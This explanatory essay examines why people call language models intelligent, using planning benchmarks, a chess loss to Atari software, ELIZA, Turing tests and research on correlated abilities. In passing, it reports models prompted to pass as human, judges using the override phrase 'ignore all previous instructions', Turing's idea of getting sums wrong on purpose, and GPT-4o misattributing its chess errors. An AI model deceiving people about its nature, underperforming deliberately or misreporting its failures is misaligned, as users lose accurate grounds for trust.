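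These results show that the general claim that language models cannot plan was out of date by the second half of 2025. It was reasonable when Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made it in the title of a 2024 paper. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, still solved only 20 of the 360 problems, but GPT-5, released that August, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely reason is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

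It may still be true of smaller models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models with up to 27 billion weights on separate parts of planning. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging which actions were possible and what each would change. They were hardly any better at judging whether a situation could ever be reached, or which facts must become true on every route to the goal, such as the package being in the truck at some point in the Paris example. The study did not include models as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, so its findings do not contradict the table. They suggest that "planning" covers at least two abilities, and that a system can improve at one without the other.

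Classical planners keep some advantages. They usually solve a problem within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. A correctly written planner produces only valid plans, but a language model can produce a faulty one that looks fine, so the researchers had to check every plan with another conventional program. Any valid plan counted as a solution in these tests, but classical planners are still well ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

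### Remembering the board and choosing a move

In the best-known contest between the two kinds of program, ChatGPT lost a chess game to software from 1979. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess* dates the match to June 2025. Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, ran the Atari 2600 game Video Chess in an emulator and passed the moves back and forth. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS*, the whole Atari program fits into four kilobytes, and Caruso had set it to beginner level. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, mixed up rooks and bishops and tried to move pieces it had already lost. It first attributed the errors to the Atari's abstract pictures of the pieces, but it did no better with standard chess notation. Caruso spent 90 minutes correcting its errors about the board, often several times in one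 turn, before ChatGPT conceded.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* attributes the defeat to memory, since ChatGPT gave sensible advice about tactics but could not keep track of the pieces. Video Chess stores what is on each square and updates that record after every move. A language model has the earlier moves in its current text, but it has to work out from them where everything now stands. GPT-4o may therefore have had all the information, but it lacked a reliable way to keep it up to date. A database does even better than Video Chess on a pure test of memory, because it returns any record exactly as it was entered.

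This was one informal game, and the result might have been different if Caruso had picked another model, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public ranking that includes models up to November 2026, confirms that GPT-4o was a terrible player. GPT-4o has a rating of −53, compared with 400 for a program that picks legal moves at random, and about one in six of GPT-4o's moves was illegal at the first attempt. But another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, has a rating of 1643 and hardly ever made an illegal move. OpenAI released it in September 2023, almost two years before the Atari game. The version of GPT-3.5 made for chat is joint last with −500.

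Newer models play much better. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) still found that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average user of chess.com. By October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the language models in chessbenchllm's ranking with 2243, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1867. A strong club player might have ratings like these.

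These ratings are rough. Gemini 4 Carbon's comes from 13 games and could plausibly be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. The two sources give nearly the same rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by almost 500 points. Even so, any of these models would probably beat Video Chess because, according to Caruso, it looks only one or two moves ahead.

Weaker language models still struggle to keep track of a game. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten leading models play one another at chess and found that the weaker ones tried more illegal moves as a game went on. Losing track of the pieces would explain this, though these models were also in worse positions by then, with fewer good moves to find.

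Chess also measures decision-making, because a player has to choose one of about thirty moves and can't take it back. Bhaskar and colleagues gave language models 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if the chess engine Stockfish calculated that it cut the expected chance of winning by at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in 89% of the positions and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 87%. Stockfish now contains a neural network, so it is no longer a classical program, but Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion with a scoring formula that people wrote. Classical programs passed the level of today's language models at choosing chess moves decades ago.

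### Who turns the problem into the program's format?

None of these classical programs could start from the problem as a person would describe it. Whitehead and Russell had already written their theorems in symbols before Newell, Simon and Shaw gave them to the Logic Theorist. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of their IQ questions for their program. A planner needs someone to list the objects, facts and actions, and Video Chess has the board and the rules built in.

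Describing a problem to a planning program takes judgement. Suppose a manager says that the package in Paris has to be in the London office by Friday. The person writing the description has to decide whether the driver's working hours matter, whether to include customs, and whether "by Friday" means Thursday night. The program cannot identify these issues itself. If the description leaves out the fact that the truck is too small for the package, the program will produce a plan that fits the description but can't be carried out. It also can't plan to send the package by train unless someone has listed trains as an option.

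The programmer's work is easy to overlook in a question that Sanghi and Dowe discuss. Joe walks three blocks east, turns right and walks four more steps, and the test-taker must work out how far he is from where he started. Sanghi and Dowe had not yet programmed this type of question, but their proposed method would take 3 and 4, apply Pythagoras's theorem and answer 5. A block is much longer than a step, so a person would either guess that the question was carelessly written and answer 5, or point out that it can't be answered without knowing the length of a block. The program would not make this judgment, because its programmer would already have made it by treating blocks and steps as the same unit.

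People also decide which problems are worth solving. Wang wrote a program to generate logical statements and keep those that were true and not trivial. In an hour it tested about 14,000 statements and kept about 1,000. Wang found the result disappointing because the program's crude rules for recognising trivial theorems let through far too many of them. The program proved theorems easily but couldn't select the ones a logician would want.

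Some of the intelligence lies in solving the problem, not just in setting it up. A student who solves an equation is reasoning, even if the teacher wrote the equation down. A person might set up a delivery problem with twenty packages in an afternoon, but could not then search its 10²⁸ situations by hand. Each kind of problem also has to be set up only once. Engineers decided long ago how to represent roads and junctions, and their route planner has since handled journeys that none of them thought about. If the engineers deserve all the credit for those routes, then the people who wrote a language model's training text and designed its training would seem to deserve all the credit for its answers.

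Language models had help in these tests too. Corrêa and colleagues gave them the planning problems in the same formal language that the planners used, along with two worked examples and a checklist of common errors. Caruso kept telling ChatGPT where its pieces were. The planning results therefore show that language models can now do the planner's part of the job, but not how well they do the person's part, which is turning an ordinary request into a well-defined problem. Corrêa and colleagues consider this one of the models' strengths and suggest combining it with the speed and guarantees of a classical planner. Researchers could measure it by describing the same 360 problems in everyday English, leaving out a few details that any adult would fill in, and counting how many each system still solved, though a classical planner by itself would solve none of them.

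Classical programs pass the textbook tests if reasoning and planning begin once the problem is in the right format, and in some cases they still do better than language models. If reasoning and planning also include working out what the problem is, the programs do only part of the job. This may partly explain why people are unimpressed by them, but it doesn't fit the route planner very well. Its users do almost no setup beyond typing or saying the name of a place, and they still don't call it intelligent.

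## How much of the judgement comes from fluent language?

Fluent language makes a machine seem much more human, but experiments have not shown that it is enough to make a machine seem intelligent. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their own sentences into questions. Siri has talked to people since 2011, yet few of them think it clever. The judgement seems to depend on whether the machine's language fits whatever the user says, and producing such language takes more than good grammar.

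### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes suggested using language to tell people from machines in 1637, in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method*. He imagined a machine that looked and moved exactly like a person, and gave two ways to tell that it wasn't one, the first of which was to talk to it. Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, and could even respond suitably when someone touched a particular part of it, for example by crying out in pain. But he didn't think it could put words together to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

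Descartes's other test was how well a machine coped with many different situations. A machine might do some things as well as a person or better, he wrote, but it would fail at others, and these failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each one. A clock tells the time more accurately than any person can, but Descartes did not think this gave it a mind.

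A talking route planner is the kind of machine Descartes described. It announces a left turn when the car reaches a certain point, much as his machine would cry out when touched, and it is better than people at one thing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, he thought it significant that people use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, which he believed no fixed mechanism could explain. Grammatical sentences alone would therefore not have impressed him.

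For most of history, only people could answer questions in fluent language, so a fluent answer was excellent evidence of thought. Evidence is stronger the less often it appears when the conclusion is false. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, give everyday examples of what listeners can learn from a sentence. Someone who says "Not all birds can fly" knows something about the world. Someone who tells a 15-year-old that they can't go to a bar has applied a rule to a fact, and someone who asks for a ride has a goal.

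The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what people say unclearly, they also think unclearly. *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that admirers of ChatGPT have reversed this and assume that whatever is clearly said must be clearly thought. Tegnér's claim doesn't imply this, though it may still be true of a particular machine. The article also says that a chatbot gives the feeling that someone is on the other side, while a computer that prints thousands of correct decimals rarely does.

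### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation without any knowledge of the subject. As *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains, the program scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has templates for splitting a sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling the parts into a reply.

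Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". The keyword "you" leads ELIZA to a template for sentences in which "you" comes before "me". ELIZA splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me", drops the opening words, and puts "hate" between the stock phrases "What makes you think I" and "you" to form its reply. The same rule would turn "It seems that you refrigerate me" into "What makes you think I refrigerate you". Weizenbaum compares the method to a foreigner with a good ear who understands only the words "I am" in a sentence, and politely asks "How long have you been", followed by the rest of the speaker's words.

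When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a vague remark or goes back to something it stored earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come to the session, and later talks about her father. When the program prints a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, she types "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword in that answer, so it goes back to her earlier remark and prints a question about whether the Bullies have anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. A therapist might have asked the same question after noticing a pattern in how men treated her.

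Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA and credited it with background knowledge and reasoning that, as Weizenbaum points out, they had supplied themselves.

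IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users wanted to be alone with ELIZA. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People later used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a conversing program with more understanding than it has.

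The anecdotes don't quite support Weizenbaum's conclusion. His daughter Miriam objected in a 2019 podcast interview that the secretary had needed somewhere to put her feelings, and that he had mistaken this for stupidity. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, though they don't think it understands them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that some users tried to expose ELIZA as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions that would make it talk nonsense. They helped keep up the illusion, which suggests they partly saw through it.

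Feeling understood is also different from judging something intelligent. When Colombatto and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT, the ratings for feelings and for intelligence formed separate groups. ELIZA seems to have appealed to people more because it was sympathetic than because it was clever. Still, it is close to ideal for separating the effect of language from the other possible explanations, because it was a classical program with no range and hardly any knowledge. It shows that a very small amount of responsive language can make people behave as though someone were listening.

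*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that ELIZA soon stops seeming like a real speaker, whereas a language model goes on seeming like one. The review replies that a longer-lasting impression is not necessarily more accurate, and that better conversation could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

### What judges notice in a Turing test

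The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have compared ELIZA with language models in a series of Turing tests. In their early tests, a judge exchanged messages with one partner and then decided whether it was a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, ELIZA in 22% and GPT-3.5 in 20%. They correctly identified real people in only 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported similar figures from a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations: 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people.

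A judge in this kind of test can call every partner human, so Jones and Bergen (2026) moved on to a harder version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and chose which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. In the first two experiments, 126 students and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Another 205 people then played 396 games of fifteen minutes.

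Some of the language models were told only that they were in a Turing test and given some background, such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | Instructions | Judges picked it as the person, 5 minutes | Judges picked it as the person, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 73% | Not tested |
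| GPT-5 | Play a character | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Play a character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | Not tested |

With the character instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it was compared with. But the bottom two rows matter more for the question of intelligence. Judges picked GPT-4o, which writes fluently on almost any subject, about as often as ELIZA, which rearranges sentences. Fluent language was therefore not enough to make a machine seem human. GPT-4.5 was no less fluent with the basic instructions, but judges picked it only half as often as with the character instructions.

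The judges' questions and reasons help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a human-sounding phrase (27%), and how the conversation flowed (23%). Style was also the most common reason in the 2023 test (35%). Some judges could say only that one of the two felt right.

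Several judges picked ELIZA as the person because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one of them didn't think an AI would be so rude. Others picked a partner as the person because it didn't know something they thought any AI should know, and these judges were right more often than most. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, though neither method has much to do with intelligence.

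So the judges already assumed that a machine would be knowledgeable and articulate, and looked for something else. Turing partly foresaw this when he suggested that a machine might have to get sums wrong on purpose. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because people now know that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than they can. A judge could correctly identify GPT-4o as the machine and still think it more intelligent than the human.

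The researchers don't attribute the successes to superficial tricks alone, since a model has to seem more human than a real person to win a game. This is a good argument that the models imitate people convincingly, but it doesn't show that judges found them intelligent, because nobody asked the judges whether they did.

### Experiments that change the language

Other experiments come closer to isolating language by changing how people receive it. In *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) had participants read a text or hear someone speak it, then guess whether a person or a computer had created it. Listeners were more likely than readers to say a person, even when a computer had generated the words. Neither a subtitled video of someone performing the text nor a voice without natural variation in pace and intonation had this effect. Schroeder and Epley had earlier found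 that recruiters thought job candidates more intelligent after hearing them make their case than after reading the same words.

A good voice can make a speaker seem more intelligent, but it can't explain why people judge language models differently from ordinary programs. Most people first used ChatGPT through text, and route planners have given spoken directions for decades.

Reading a language model's replies also changes how people see it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone ran four experiments with ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, in which some people read sample replies and others talked to the model. According to QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), even brief exposure led people to credit the models with more agency, and in some cases more experience. An earlier study by the same group, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*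 (2024), found that after reading a model's replies, people saw agency and experience as less uniquely human.

Reading the chosen examples sometimes had a larger effect than using the chatbot. The researchers suggest that many people who used it asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the examples showed humour, creativity or unusual reasoning. If this is right, what the model wrote about seems to have mattered as well as its fluency, because it presumably wrote its factual answers just as fluently, but they did less to make it seem to have a mind.

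*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This effect comes from wording alone, but it is an effect on trust in an answer, not on ratings of intelligence. A driver could trust a route more because it came with a long explanation and still not think the route planner intelligent.

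What people hear about a language model may affect their judgement of it less than what it writes. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computing machinery. The choice of description had no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to the models. The short videos that Chen and colleagues used did change people's ratings, so perhaps a news story is too weak to do so. People in Stone's study also rated ChatGPT as more capable of thinking than infants, animals and robots, but less capable than adults.

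*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people attribute beliefs, intentions and goals even to machines that they admit have none. They did this most reliably when a machine used language and responded to what they did. ELIZA, which repeated the user's own words back, fits this description better than a route planner that speaks stock phrases. But none of these experiments varied how well an answer was written while keeping its quality the same, and then asked how intelligent the system was, so any estimate of how much of the judgement comes from fluency is still a guess.

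### Command of language and the thinking behind it

The judgement could be right even if fluency caused it, but Mahowald and colleagues explain why it would need support beyond fluency. They separate formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional competence depends on abilities that are not specific to language, including reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

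They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or listen to music. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, lose nearly all their language, but some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations.

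Mahowald and colleagues therefore call it a fallacy to infer that something good at language must also be good at thinking. For their examples, they gave five systems of increasing power the opening words "The meaning of life is" and let each continue. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote grammatical sentences, but at least one is hard to make sense of: "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". GPT-4's continuation was both grammatical and sensible.

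GPT-4o shows the same gap at a higher level. It could give sensible advice about chess tactics but played terribly, so anyone who judged its play by its advice would have greatly overestimated it.

The brain evidence doesn't settle how separate the two kinds of competence are. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even if an adult's brain handles them separately, they need not have developed separately. Language may also shape kinds of thinking that nobody has tested in people with aphasia. Findings about the brain also may not apply to language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked inside several models for a similar division. It found little overlap between the parts that handled formal and functional tasks, but also little between the parts that handled different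 formal tasks, so the models had no clear counterpart to the brain's single language network.

Arguably, nobody judges a language model by its grammar alone. People ask it questions, and a good answer to an open-ended question needs more than correct form. Suppose someone asks whether they can take their 15-year-old niece to a bar for her mother's birthday. A useful reply has to take account of local law, notice that the bar may serve food, and perhaps suggest phoning ahead. A system that had mastered English but nothing else could write a well-formed reply, but would get it right only by luck. If a system keeps getting such questions right, its answers are evidence of its knowledge and reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues describe Turing's idea in the same way, as a test that uses language to examine the thinking behind it.

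The reply is good, but it applies only to people who ask questions the machine might get wrong and who can recognise a wrong answer. The Turing test judges who stuck to small talk did not ask such questions. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject and is impressed by a confident paragraph cannot tell whether the answer is wrong, so they can judge only its form.

Newer models have strengthened the reply. When Mahowald and colleagues last revised their assessment, in April 2024, they judged that language models had nearly human command of English but were patchy at the thinking that language is used for. Since then, language models have caught up with the best classical planners on the problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. Those problems did not test writing, and a program checked the plans, so good style could not affect the results.

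This makes the verdict on the models out of date, but the distinction between fluency and thinking still holds. Mahowald and colleagues argued that predicting text teaches a model linguistic form much more reliably than it teaches thinking, and noted that developers were already turning to more specialised training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both wrote fluent English, but GPT-5 did far better on the planning problems. So two models can be about equally fluent but differ greatly in which problems they can solve.

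A survey repeated every year with the same question could show whether people judge language models' intelligence mainly by fluency or by reasoning. The models have been fluent since at least 2023 but have become much better at reasoning since then. Their intelligence ratings should therefore have stayed roughly level if people judge mainly by fluency, and risen if they judge by reasoning. The comparison would need to allow for people getting used to the technology.

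### Machines that talk and machines that don't

Using language is not enough for people to call a machine intelligent. No one thinks a cash machine is clever because it displays "thank you". Siri and Alexa answer questions in complete sentences, but Ladak and colleagues' participants rated both below ChatGPT for agency. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* likewise reports that people generally attribute more agency to language models than to simpler voice assistants. Højer and colleagues' respondents also ranked customer-support chatbots below language models. The impression of intelligence can disappear quickly when a customer-service bot responds to an unusual problem by repeating the same three options.

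Fluent language isn't necessary for the judgement either. People have credited AlphaZero, Deep Blue and ENIAC with planning or thinking, though none of them could hold a conversation. People even see intentions in moving shapes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of moving triangles and a circle, and the participants described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

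These cases make it hard to attribute people's low opinion of ordinary programs to the programs' lack of language. That explanation requires people to infer that something bad at language is also bad at thinking, and they generally don't. A person with global aphasia who plays chess well strikes people as intelligent, yet they judge a chess program of the same strength differently, even though it can say just as little. But they also know much more about the person, including that people who play chess well can usually do many other things.

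Language could still matter a great deal without being necessary or sufficient. People with no special knowledge can come to see a language model as intelligent after a few exchanges, whereas a chess program has to beat a world champion before people call it intelligent, and even then they may later change their minds. Conversation lets ordinary users test a machine themselves on subjects they know, but most people can't tell a brilliant chess move from a good one.

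This kind of language is difficult to give to a narrow program, though. Suppose engineers made a route planner talk like a language model, but only about routes. It could explain why it had avoided a tunnel. But if the driver asked for a road that wouldn't make a nervous passenger sick, or a stop that would suit a bored six-year-old, it would have to know about passengers and children as well as roads. Without that knowledge, it would turn away much of what the driver said and soon sound like the customer-service bot.

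## How much of it comes from the range of things a language model can do?

Range explains why people don't call ordinary programs intelligent better than fluent language does. Nobody expects a chess program that wins to be good at explaining a lease, but people who see a language model explain a lease well may expect it to manage a tax form too. On this account, people call a system intelligent when its success at one task leads them to expect success at others. Descartes relied on much the same idea in his second test, which was how well a machine copes with many different situations.

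If people call language models intelligent partly because the models can do many different things, that would help explain why the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues valued generalization and adaptability so highly. But machines with almost no range have also impressed people. Cicero plays only one board game, yet people credited it with more agency than ChatGPT.

### Do abilities go together?

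Among people, success at one mental task is evidence of ability at others. For example, those with better verbal skills tend to have better memories and spatial skills. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

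Suppose someone scores 115 on a vocabulary test, where the average is 100. If the correlation between vocabulary and spatial scores is 0.5, the best guess for their score on a spatial test marked on the same scale is 107.5, half as far above the average. That is a useful clue, but many people with large vocabularies have poor spatial skills. Psychologists also calculate a general factor, a statistical summary of what all the tests have in common, which typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

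Specialised programs would not show this pattern. If twelve programs each got full marks on a different one of twelve tests and zero on the other eleven, the correlation between any two tests would be about −0.09. It is slightly negative because a program that passes one test always fails the other.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo objected to giving machines IQ tests partly because there was no natural population of machines in which to check which abilities are correlated. Language models now come closer to being such a population. In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac collected the test results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut the list to 591 by removing models that seemed too similar. They compared the remaining models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. All the correlations were positive, with an average of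 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. By this measure, language models' abilities are more closely correlated than people's.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. All twelve used text and none tested spatial ability, while tests for people cover a wider range of abilities. Many were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and raises correlations. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people's scores on verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, and the models' scores on the shorter tests still correlated at 0.63. A harder problem is that developers often make new models by modifying or merging old ones, so even the reduced list of 591 may contain many closely related models.

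A common factor is also not enough to make something intelligent. If someone timed several hundred phones opening a map, loading a game and editing a video, the results would probably correlate strongly because a faster processor helps with all three, but nobody would conclude that the phones had general intelligence. Something similar may be true of language models, since those with more weights tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54).

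These correlations show that a model that did better than other models at history usually did better than them at math too. They don't mean that each model was equally good at everything. The average model answered 65% of the US history questions correctly but only 18% of a set of grade-school math problems.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. A test of intelligence needs problems that are new to whoever takes it, but a language model's training data may have included similar ones. A student who had memorised the past papers in every subject would also do well in all of them. Ilić and Gignac recall Detterman's response to IBM's Watson beating two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Detterman pointed out that IBM had designed Watson for that quiz, and thought it would probably do badly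 at reasoning.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

People can form expectations about a language model without statistics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

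For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore focused on pairs where it was likely to, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. The model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A mistake in chemistry would probably affect people's expectations for a question about metabolism, but a correct answer about a TV sitcom would not affect their expectations for arithmetic.

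This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which one success makes people expect success everywhere. However, the participants knew from the start they were judging a language model, and they were willing to estimate its chances on law and logic questions before seeing any of its answers. If they had been asked about a route planner, most would presumably have put its chances in law at zero. People may already believe that language models can do a wide range of things, and use individual answers only to adjust that belief.

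Seeing how a language model answers one question can mislead people about how it will answer another. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a soccer player held after several swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

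Vafa and colleagues also checked how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. This suggests that a more capable model can be riskier to rely on, because people trust it with questions it can't answer. But the evidence is weak, because the worst and best scores were close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model) and the researchers predicted people's expectations instead of asking them about each model.

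People also expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 math problems from an international school assessment. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. Its chance of solving a problem did not depend on how hard people found it. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of the 222 participants who predicted another person's performance.

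They also judged ChatGPT's general ability as they might judge a student's. They lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This is sensible with people, because someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always do simple sums, but it was a mistake with ChatGPT.

In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a math problem to a person or to the AI, and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. The researchers had picked problems on which the two had different strengths.

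| Type of problem | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, with an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both types of problem when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human features. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the AI performed identically in both groups, so some people expected it to be good at everything partly because it seemed human.

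The same reasoning can make people expect too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where to install the seat and a reply about brands of baby food both fail to answer the question, but the second seems much stranger. Of the participants who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The chatbot was highly accurate, and a strange mistake was no sign that it would do badly on other questions.

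These experiments show that people treat each of a language model's answers as evidence of a general ability, as the explanation from range requires. They also show that this assumption can be wrong for a particular model. Participants were not asked how intelligent the system was.

### The General Problem Solver

If range makes a program seem intelligent, a classical program with a wide enough range should seem intelligent too. Newell, Simon and Shaw tried to build one in 1957, the year after they completed the Logic Theorist. They called it the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and separated its method for solving problems from the facts about each kind of problem.

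John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (AI Magazine, 1992) explains the method with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. GPS compares the present situation with the goal and picks out the most important difference, here a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then looks for an action that reduces this difference, such as taking a flight. The traveller cannot board a plane yet because she isn't at the airport and has no ticket, so GPS treats getting to the airport and buying a ticket as smaller problems and applies the same method to each. The method would work equally well for rearranging a logical formula.

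The textbook chapter *GPS* describes the aim as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Some AI researchers expected it to begin a new era. The chapter quotes Simon's announcement that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". So at least one person attributed thought to classical programs when a general one seemed within reach, though as a co-inventor he was not a neutral judge.

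Describing a problem suitably for the General Problem Solver turned out to be most of the difficulty. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version with only two complete subjects, symbolic logic and a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The general part of the program took up about 4,700 units of memory, the logic part 2,100 and the puzzle part 900. Almost 40% of the problem-solving program was therefore specific to one subject or the other.

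For each subject, a programmer had to give GPS the possible actions, the differences that mattered, their order of importance, and a table showing which actions reduced which differences. GPS also needed special routines for reading and comparing the objects. Newell worked through what adding trigonometry would take, using the logic part as a checklist of eighteen items, and admitted that adding a subject "still requires an intimate knowledge" of how GPS worked. He even changed the general part for some runs of the river puzzle, using a different top-level routine that nobody had tried on anything else.

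Language models also depend on people for their range, since they learned from text that people wrote. But a user who wants help with trigonometry only has to ask. With the General Problem Solver (GPS), the user would have had to find a programmer who understood its internal conventions and wait for that person to do the work.

Later classical programs made it easier to give a program a new problem. Planners accept new problems in a standard format, and general game-playing programs can play a new board game once someone has described its rules. Both have far more range than a route planner, but they can only handle problems that can be described in their format. A program that can play any game with fixed rules and a limited number of moves still can't help a player write to a tournament organiser.

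### A computer with ten thousand programs

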